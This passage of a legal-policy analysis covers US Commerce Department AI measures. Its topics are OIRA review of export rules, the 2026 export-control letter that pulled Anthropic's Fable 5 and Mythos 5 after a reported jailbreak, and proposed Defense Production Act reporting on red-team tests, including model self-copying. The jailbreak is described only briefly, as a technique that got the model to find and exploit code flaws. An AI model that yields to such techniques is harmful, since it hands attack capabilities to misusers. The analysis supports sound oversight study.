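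BIS may have given OIRA a fuller assessment in a separate document that was not added to the docket, although the order requires agencies to release these assessments after issuing a rule. If it did not, it must have considered its written explanation sufficient.

### Review is commoner than exemption

The rules for which BIS's label is on record follow a fairly consistent pattern.

| Rule | Label under Executive Order 12866 | Subject to OIRA review? | Published economic evidence |
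|---|---|---|---|
| Military users in China, Russia and Venezuela, April 2020 | Significant, not economically significant | Yes | Hours of paperwork; security benefit in words |
| Water cannons, October 2020 | Not significant | No | Hours of paperwork |
| Classified evidence in court, October 2020 | Not significant | No | None |
| Advanced chips, October 2022 | Significant | Yes | No supporting documents in docket |
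| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Significant | Yes | 800 more submissions; no dollar figure |

BIS did not claim to be outside Executive Order 12866 in any of the four rules whose rulemaking lists are quoted here. The two rules that did not go through OIRA review skipped it because they were minor, a reason that applies equally to rules unrelated to security. The three with the largest consequences were all subject to review, but none came with a published estimate of its costs and benefits in dollars. Five rules are a small sample, but they suggest that a security rule is more likely to go through OIRA with a thin analysis than to avoid review.

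For an agency mainly worried about Circular A-4, this is a more promising precedent than the military and foreign affairs exclusion. The agency would only need OIRA to agree that the rule was significant for some reason other than its economic effect, and to accept a written account of the danger. It wouldn't have to prove that testing AI models was a military function. But it would depend on OIRA's goodwill, and a White House that disliked the rule could insist on the full analysis. A safety agency imposing obligations on American companies at home might also be treated less leniently than BIS, which benefits from a long tradition of treating export controls as foreign policy.

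### The end of enforcement and the failed replacement

On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to apply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told BIS not to enforce it in the meantime, according to *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a summary by the law firm Reed Smith. BIS also promised a replacement, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law firm O'Melveny pointed out that the older chip restrictions of 2022 and 2023 still applied, including the need for US approval to send advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

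BIS suspended one of its most ambitious rules by telling its own enforcement staff not to apply it. It didn't issue another rule or publish a comparison of the costs and benefits of stopping. The text of the rule stayed in the regulations, so companies had to rely on the government's word that it wouldn't enforce it.

A formal repeal required a new rule and therefore another submission to OIRA. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 listed the replacement among BIS's three most important planned actions, describing it as an interim final rule that would rescind the Biden framework and set up a "streamlined" one. OIRA received it on February 26, 2026, as a final rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026).

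The draft may have differed less from the Biden rule than the department had implied. It would still have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls* reports that Reuters had seen a document that included the option of tying exports of 200,000 chips or more to investment in American data centres or to security guarantees from the buyer's government. Since the government never published the draft, outsiders cannot check whether the text OIRA received included those terms.

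Commerce withdrew the draft on March 13, after 15 days. Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported that the department had sent it to other agencies for feedback, and quoted an official who said it "was always a draft and remains a draft". Nobody gave a reason for the withdrawal. Executive Order 12866 would have required a written explanation if OIRA had formally returned the draft, but it requires none when an agency withdraws one. The other agencies may have objected, the White House may have asked for changes, or Commerce may have changed its mind. Whatever the reason, the process affected an export rule with a national security purpose, and there is no sign that a cost-benefit study influenced the outcome.

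BIS continued to change its chip policy in smaller steps. A final rule in January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial for exports of certain chips to China and Macau with case-by-case review, subject to conditions on supply, customer security and testing in the United States. On May 31, BIS issued guidance confirming that the 2023 licence requirements still covered foreign branches of companies based in China and other restricted countries. BTW Media later found that the government's regulatory agenda still listed the repeal of the Diffusion Rule as unfinished, now merged with a related project. Until BIS completes the repeal, the licence requirement for model weights remains in the regulations, and Commerce could in principle start enforcing it by withdrawing the May 2025 instruction.

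## What happened when Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026?

In June 2026, Commerce restricted Anthropic's most advanced models by sending the company a letter on a Friday afternoon rather than issuing a rule. Within hours, Anthropic had switched off two models for every customer worldwide. Commerce withdrew the restrictions 18 days later. This is the clearest case so far of the US government using a national security power to take an AI model off the market. The letter very probably needed neither OIRA review nor a Circular A-4 analysis.

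### The voluntary testing order

Ten days before the letter, on June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity. The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to do two things. They had to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are above it. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

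- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the government could have a model well over 30 days before the public does. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models.

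That disclaimer mattered to people in the industry. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes how the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders. They worried, among other things, that voluntary review could become licensing. The version the president signed twelve days later cut the access period from 90 days to 30 and kept the disclaimer.

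The government was already testing models by agreement with developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, and its predecessor had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, when CAISI had already completed more than 40 assessments. The order gave the decisive judgement to the NSA rather than CAISI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined, and that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers decline to take part.

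### The letter of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

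Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a "jailbreak", a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites an administration official who said the government asked Anthropic to pause the release and failed to persuade it. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing before that about a national security threat. The accounts give different impressions, but they could describe the same few hours.

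The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting either model, moving it between or within foreign countries, or releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter revising or cancelling it. A breach would bring criminal and civil penalties.

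The letter left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its older models running. The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, possibly including some it needed to fix the problem.

### The partial release and the end of the controls

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on June 14 asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On June 26 Lutnick wrote again, allowing access to Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights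 limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

On the same day, at the government's request but without any published legal order, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection to making such a process "the long-term default". Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

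Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, and the company restored general access to Fable 5 the next day. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), from the law firm Spencer Fane, lists three commitments that Lutnick's letter attributes to Anthropic: to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols and standards for model releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

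Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The episode therefore left users with a small lasting inconvenience, in addition to the 18 days without the models.

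### How an is-informed letter works, and why it is probably not a rule

Lutnick's letter was an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company. Several sections of the export regulations let BIS send one when it sees an unacceptable risk in who might receive an item or how they might use it. The requirement begins when the company receives the letter. BIS doesn't publish these letters, so other companies may learn of one only if the recipient discloses it or it leaks.

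BIS had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductors and chipmaking equipment going to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Those letters typically concerned dealings with specific customers and often preceded a broader public restriction. The June 2026 letter was the first to cover every foreign national in the world.

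Lutnick's letter had legal force, but it named one company and two of its products, so it probably lacked the "general applicability" that Executive Order 12866 requires of a rule. If so, Commerce did not have to send OIRA a draft, assess costs and benefits, or follow Circular A-4, and it did not need the military and foreign affairs exclusion.

A letter does not need a full impact analysis, however large its economic effect. Suppose the two models earned $10 million a day. Eighteen days offline would cost $180 million in sales, before counting any loss to customers. A rule with that effect would need the analysis because it exceeds the $100 million threshold.

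The letter required only Anthropic to act, and the order's definition depends on whom a statement binds. This weakens the argument that the letter was general in substance because it cut off hundreds of millions of people. That argument would be stronger if Commerce sent the same letter to every leading developer, since it would then be setting a common standard.

The other two requirements define a rule more broadly. The Administrative Procedure Act counts statements of "general or particular applicability" as rules, so the letter to Anthropic might be one, but ECRA exempts BIS from the act's notice-and-comment procedure. The ten-for-one order can cover a costly instruction to a single company, so it might have applied to the letter, but there is no public sign that OMB asked Commerce for ten repeals.

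Commerce also sent the letter without interagency review. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that none had taken place and none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to sign off on an is-informed letter. So Commerce needed less agreement within the government to impose this worldwide restriction than it would ordinarily seek before deciding one company's application for a licence under it.

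### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The administration gave two main reasons for the restrictions. In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Officials speaking to the press emphasised the jailbreak. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, perhaps for a few weeks. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

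The reasons are consistent with each other if only the safeguards kept an ordinary Fable 5 user from the abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. A foreign intelligence service that could reliably remove Fable 5's safeguards would then have those abilities for the price of a subscription.

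Anthropic denied that the jailbreak did this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, said the technique essentially asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company stressed that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It thought applying the government's standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases.

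Anthropic later said that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement did not mention. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It reported that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, restricting Fable 5 did little to keep that particular ability from anyone.

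Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. The 80 security experts lend the result some outside support, and the company reports that CAISI's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government has not published its evidence. Kessler denied that the decision rested on a phone call and told Congress that it followed an evaluation of the risks, which he attributed to CAISI. Without seeing that evaluation, outsiders can't tell whether the government knew of something worse than the Amazon report. The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of how serious this jailbreak was. It doesn't settle whether the safeguards would have withstood months of work by a skilled foreign agency, and Anthropic expects someone to find universal jailbreaks eventually.

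### Is using a model remotely an export?

The letter cited two legal powers. The first, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence" user or use in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, is part of ECRA and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Both apply only to exports and similar transfers, so Commerce had to treat a person's use of a model over the internet as such a transfer.

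The difficulty is that users of Fable 5 never receive it. They send a prompt to Anthropic's servers and get back an answer. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might regard as the export:

- **The model's weights.** They fit the law best, since whoever has them has the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights would affect some foreign employees and hardly any customers.
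- **The model's answers.** The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Instructions for a cyberattack might qualify, if they concern controlled attack software, but a recipe for soup would not.
- **Access to the running model.** This would justify the whole of Commerce's restriction, but it has the weakest support in existing law.

The rule on deemed exports raises the same problem. Under this rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California counts as an export to the engineer's home country. The rule requires a "release", and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release if it doesn't reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to say that a chatbot's reply reveals the model behind it.

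Commerce's best response may be distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the finished version that computers run, yet the regulations exclude that finished version from deemed exports. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should make a chat with Fable 5 a deemed export when it doesn't make a finished program one.

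Earlier practice also counts against Commerce. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill suggests that BIS did not already have that power, although legislators sometimes pass laws just to remove doubt.

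The letter's scope is a separate weakness. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but Lutnick restricted everyone except US citizens and lawful residents, including people in allied countries. Commerce could defend this as a precaution against diversion, since a Chinese agency could open an account through a front company in Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis to the concern about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for using that concern to justify a worldwide restriction.

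The regulations also exempt software that has been widely disseminated, according to the Harvard essay. If sending a prompt to Fable 5 counts as receiving the model, then Anthropic had arguably released it to the public three days before the letter, and the exemption might apply. Mythos 5 went to only a few partners, so the argument wouldn't cover that model.

Commerce could in principle have revived the AI Diffusion Rule's unenforced licence requirement for model weights. But that requirement would not have stopped people from using a model remotely, and Commerce would have had to enforce a Biden rule that the administration had condemned.

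### The procedure for emerging technologies

An export control expert told Freifeld and Shepardson that Commerce had apparently never used the emerging-technology power in this way before. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before it identifies a technology as emerging. They also asked what allowed Commerce to skip that process if it had not completed it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

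ECRA's exemption from notice and comment doesn't obviously rebut their argument, because it frees BIS from a procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act, while the process they cited is in ECRA itself. Kessler's testimony doesn't rebut it either, because he compared is-informed letters with the interagency review of licence applications, which is a different procedure.

Commerce could reply that Congress allowed "interim" controls so that the department could act before a slow process was complete. That reading is reasonable for a real emergency, but it would let Commerce control almost any new technology first and identify it later, or never. In this case, Commerce withdrew the controls before any public process began. Commerce could also drop this argument and rely on section 744.22 alone, which has no such procedure but is tied to military intelligence.

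### Questions in Congress

The four House members asked twelve questions. They wanted the technical evaluations behind the decision, the date the government first raised its concern with Anthropic, and the criteria for restoring access. They also asked whether other public models had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had sent similar letters to other developers or intended to. They asked for a reply by June 26, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls.

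At the July hearing, the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the route in the June executive order. He said he expected more rules on frontier releases. But when a Republican member asked about the agency's policies, he said he doubted that more regulation meant more national security.

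If BIS writes a general rule on model releases, it will probably have to send the rule to OIRA, as it did with the Diffusion Rule. BIS would avoid this by continuing to act by letter.

### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the directive and negotiated, and one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, used Fable 5 to build and run its legal software. On June 23, it filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal court in Washington, DC. The company asked the judge to vacate the directive and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcing it, The Next Web (2026) reported.

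Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the directive went beyond both ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main statute behind US sanctions, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). IEEPA bars the government from restricting "informational materials", and Legion argued that this protects Fable 5. That protection may not help Legion much, because Commerce relied on ECRA, which has no identical clause.

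ECRA bars most ordinary challenges under the Administrative Procedure Act, so Legion's more promising claim is that Commerce had no power over remote access. That claim depends on what counts as an export.

The court does not appear to have ruled on that question. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so the government could ask the judge to dismiss the case as moot, meaning nothing is left to decide. Legion could respond that Lutnick expressly kept the option of reimposing the licence requirement. Courts are often reluctant to let a defendant end a case by stopping conduct it could resume. No public report seems to cover what happened in the case after June. The legal theory behind the letter therefore remains untested, and Commerce can use it again.

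### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their August 1 deadline. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for it to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview it gave to industry, which meant large companies could prepare for a standard that their smaller competitors had not read.

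Most of what is known about the document comes from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, requested the records on August 7. The government produced 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little. The two sides then agreed to narrow the request to the framework's text, the identity of the trusted partners, the terms for companies joining a related clearinghouse on software flaws, and the legal authority for both schemes.

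On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index the government had to supply, which lists a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld that document under exemptions for classified information, information that another statute keeps secret, and internal deliberations and legal advice, and does not appear to have published the framework since.

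On October 13, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…* that it was unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question could matter to allies such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

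Executive Order 12866 probably doesn't cover the framework either, because a voluntary arrangement isn't meant to have the force of law. OIRA reviews some guidance anyway, but there is no public evidence that it reviewed this document or that anyone estimated the framework's costs and benefits.

### Does this amount to licensing?

In August, Conner argued in the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. In his view, they let the president set the standards for new models, choose who gets early access and decide when the public may use them. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already called the June order a de facto licensing regime when the GPT-5.6 restrictions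 appeared. According to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), CNBC reported in July that the administration had begun dictating which organisations could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves.

A White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases, and section 3(c) of the June order disclaims any licensing requirement. Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory scheme in that order, which invoked no statute that would support one.

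Legally, the administration is largely right. A licensing system normally makes it illegal to act without permission, and no known rule requires a US developer to get permission before releasing a model to Americans. The Anthropic letter did require a licence, but only for foreign access to two models and only for 18 days. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to.

The critics describe more accurately how a developer would probably behave. OpenAI received its request two weeks after Commerce forced a competitor's models offline, and Kessler later told Congress that BIS could take similar action against companies that avoided the voluntary route. A developer deciding whether to refuse has to consider that it could lose its newest product for weeks, even if it thinks it would eventually win in court.

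The government could also use procurement, a less dramatic way to make participation compulsory. Tillipman argues that agencies could favour suppliers whose models have been through the framework, and later make participation a condition of federal contracts. Those suppliers could pass the requirement on to AI developers that never deal with the government directly. Her example is the government's security programme for cloud services, which began as OMB guidance, soon became a practical requirement for selling to agencies, and was eventually written into law.

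## Did Defense Production Act reporting for AI avoid regulatory review?

About two years before its letter to Anthropic, Commerce tried to require every leading AI developer in the United States to report regularly to the government on its largest models and the results of their safety tests. The Biden administration relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that lets the President direct industry and gather information from it for national defense. BIS began with a mandatory survey of some developers, which probably didn't count as a rule and so needed no OIRA review. It then proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, and that rule was subject to review.

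The proposed reporting rule is a better test of the military and foreign affairs exclusion than export controls are. BIS has little choice about sending export rules to OIRA, because the exclusion doesn't cover procurement or trade in non-defense goods. The reporting rule involved neither, so BIS could at least have argued that it pertained to a military function.

### The power to demand information

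The DPA originally had seven titles, but in 1953 Congress let four lapse, including those that let the government requisition property and set prices and wages, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Of the three that remain, Title I lets the government put its orders ahead of those from a company's other customers, and Title III lets it pay companies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and general powers, including section 705, the basis for the AI reports.

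Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the President obtain information from "any person", require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. The President can do this "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", so the government doesn't need to make a rule first. The information must be necessary or appropriate for administering the Act, but the President has discretion to decide what qualifies. The section expressly allows studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. President Obama delegated the power to the Commerce Department in 2012, and Commerce passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security.

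How far the power reaches depends on what "national defense" means. In its proposed rule, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), BIS quoted the statute's definition, which covers "programs for military and energy production or construction", certain aid to foreign nations, and "homeland security, stockpiling, space, and any directly related activity". The definition doesn't mention AI or public safety in general, but "homeland security" and "any directly related activity" are broad enough that their scope is open to argument.

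### A shorter comment period

Section 709 of the DPA, as printed in the U.S. Code, exempts DPA regulations from sections 551 to 559 of the APA, which include the ordinary notice-and-comment procedure. But it imposes a similar procedure, under which the agency must publish the regulation in the *Federal Register*, allow at least 30 days for public comment, consider every comment and publish written responses with the final text.

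An agency can postpone this step if it finds that "urgent and compelling circumstances" make the step impracticable. The agency must publish that finding with its reasons, the regulation must be temporary, and the public must still get 30 days to comment before any regulation becomes final.

Congress added these duties to the DPA in 1992. Before then, an agency issuing a regulation only had to state that it had consulted industry representatives or that special circumstances had prevented it. A court couldn't invalidate the regulation even if it found the statement inaccurate.

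The DPA gives an agency much less procedural freedom than ECRA, which lets BIS issue binding export rules without asking for comments. Section 709 of the DPA also doesn't exempt rules from the APA's judicial review provisions, as ECRA does, so a developer could have asked a court to strike down a DPA reporting rule as unreasoned. Section 709 doesn't mention OIRA or Executive Order 12866. For a rule that goes through two full OIRA reviews, shortening the usual 60-day comment period to 30 days would cut the total from 240 days to 210.

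### The survey of January 2024

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI, on October 30, 2023. He told the Commerce Department to use the DPA to collect information on an ongoing basis from companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to block such uses. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

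The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. It later called this a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

The survey bound only the companies that received it, so, like the later letter to Anthropic, it was probably not a rule under Executive Order 12866. If it was not a rule, BIS obtained safety information from leading developers without a regulatory review or a cost-benefit assessment, although the Paperwork Reduction Act separately requires OMB to clear such surveys. BIS could in principle have sent the same companies a new survey every quarter. But it would have had to know which companies to ask, whereas a general rule would have also required a company training a large model in secret to report.

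### What the proposed rule required

BIS published its proposed rule on September 11, 2024. It would have applied to any US person or organisation that did either of the following, or planned to within six months:

- trained an AI model using more than 10²⁶ operations;
- acquired, built or came into possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training and internal networking faster than 300 gigabits per second.

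A cluster running at the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, so a training run of that size would take longer, perhaps a month. The cluster threshold therefore covered clusters that could produce a reportable model fairly quickly, whether or not the owner had said it would train one. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, with a threshold a thousand times lower than for other models.

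A covered company would have emailed BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October, listing its relevant activities for the following six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to answer any requests for clarification. Once a company had nothing left to report, it would still have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters.

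The questions would have covered the company's training plans, who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected the weights and the training process from theft or tampering. They would also have covered the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. BIS wanted to know about tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

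But the rule did not require developers to run such tests. A developer that had done little testing would have had little to report, and BIS could not have used the rule to delay a release if the results were alarming. The public would probably not have seen developers' answers either, because section 705(d) of the DPA prohibits publishing or disclosing them unless the President determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defense.

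### Reviewed, but too cheap for a full analysis

Under the heading "Rulemaking Requirements", BIS reported that the proposal "has been determined to be a significant regulatory action" under Executive Order 12866, which made it subject to OIRA review. BIS explained at length why the reports were essential to national defense, but it didn't claim that the rule pertained to a military function. It also didn't state which of the order's four tests of significance the rule met, though the rule very likely qualified because it was novel.

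This is good evidence that using a defense statute doesn't by itself take a domestic AI rule out of OIRA review, but weaker evidence of what the exclusion legally means. The President had ordered BIS to collect this information, so BIS had little reason to fear that OIRA would block the rule and little to gain from a dispute about the exclusion. An agency that expected OIRA to oppose its rule might have argued that the exclusion applied.

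The Federal Register notice contains no regulatory impact analysis and no dollar estimate of costs or benefits. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that the new survey would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two weeks of one employee's time every quarter.

The 5,000 hours a year that BIS estimated would cost roughly $1 million at $200 an hour, or $2.5 million at $500 an hour, a plausible rate for senior engineers and lawyers. Each hour would have to cost $20,000 for the total to reach $100 million, and $40,000 to reach $200 million, the threshold for a full analysis in 2024. BIS may well have underestimated the work, since security staff, testers and lawyers would all have wanted to check the answers. But even ten times as many hours at $500 each would cost only $25 million.

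The rule could also have imposed costs beyond paperwork. BIS described the information as "extremely sensitive", and a leak could have exposed a developer's plans to competitors or helped a thief find its model weights. Some companies might also have kept their training runs just below the reporting threshold. These effects are hard to estimate, but they would have had to be very large to bring the rule near $200 million a year.

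We therefore can't infer much about special treatment for security rules from the lack of a full analysis. A civilian safety agency proposing the same reports would probably not have needed one either. The AI Diffusion Rule is different, because a single large lost sale could have pushed its effects over the threshold. For the reporting rule, the DPA gave BIS the legal power to demand the information, a way to keep it confidential and a shorter comment period. BIS used that shorter period, closing comments on October 11, exactly 30 days after publication.

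Because section 709 requires public comment, BIS also had to address the rule's effect on small businesses under the Regulatory Flexibility Act, which it usually doesn't have to do for its export rules. It certified that the rule would not have a significant impact on a substantial number of small businesses, because only large, wealthy technology companies could afford that much computing power.

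### Did safety reporting stretch the statute?

An opponent of the rule could argue that BIS was using an industrial supply law to regulate safety. Section 705 supports the administration of the DPA, whose main tools are priority orders and production subsidies. It isn't obvious how knowing that a chatbot can help someone make a biological weapon would help an official decide which company should deliver first or which factory needs a loan. Questions about whether a product might copy itself are also far from BIS's ordinary industry surveys, most of which, by its own description, cover employment, supply chains, finances, production and research.

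BIS answered by connecting each kind of information to the defense industry. Manufacturers were already using AI in military aircraft, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software, and more capable models could improve these products. The government therefore needed to know which companies were building such models. It also needed safety test results, because an unreliable model could cause accidents in military use, and security details, because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model the armed forces relied on. These are reasonable grounds for collecting most of the information.

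The connection is looser for dangers unrelated to military purchases. BIS argued that foreign adversaries or terrorists might use the models to develop weapons, and that the reports would show whether the government should invest in defenses. The Act's text gives this argument some support, because its definition of national defense includes homeland security and Title III lets the government pay for new production. The argument is stronger for biological weapons and cyberattacks than for a model that escapes its developer's control without any enemy's involvement.

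The government has the better argument against a separate objection, that the rule covered companies with no defense business. A developer that had never sold anything to the military would have had to report every quarter because of the size of its training runs. But section 705 reaches "any person", and a study of what industry could supply in an emergency has to include companies that don't supply the military yet.

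Libertarian critics object to the DPA's expansion more generally. In *The Defense Production Act*, a Cato Institute essay, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have used the law to subsidise favoured industries under "an ever-expanding definition of national defense". Recent spending gives that complaint some force. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the Energy Department put $42 million of DPA money towards a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and promised up to $50 million for power transmission in Virginia and West Virginia. The DPA's definition of national defense expressly mentions energy production, so the pipeline has firmer textual support than safety tests on a chatbot, though a defender of AI reporting could say that 5,000 hours of paperwork a year is a modest use of the law compared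 with building pipelines.

No court appears to have ruled on the question. I read the text as favouring the government on reports about weapons, cyberattacks and theft, but I am less sure about the rest.

### What became of the rule

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Three days later he signed another order to remove "certain existing AI policies and directives" that he regarded as barriers to innovation. BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule, so the quarterly reporting requirement never took effect.

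The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports but not the power to require them, because section 705 is part of a statute and Commerce's authority to use it came from the 2012 delegation. As long as Congress kept the DPA in force, a later president could order the reports again, or BIS could send developers another survey.

### New threats to use the DPA on AI

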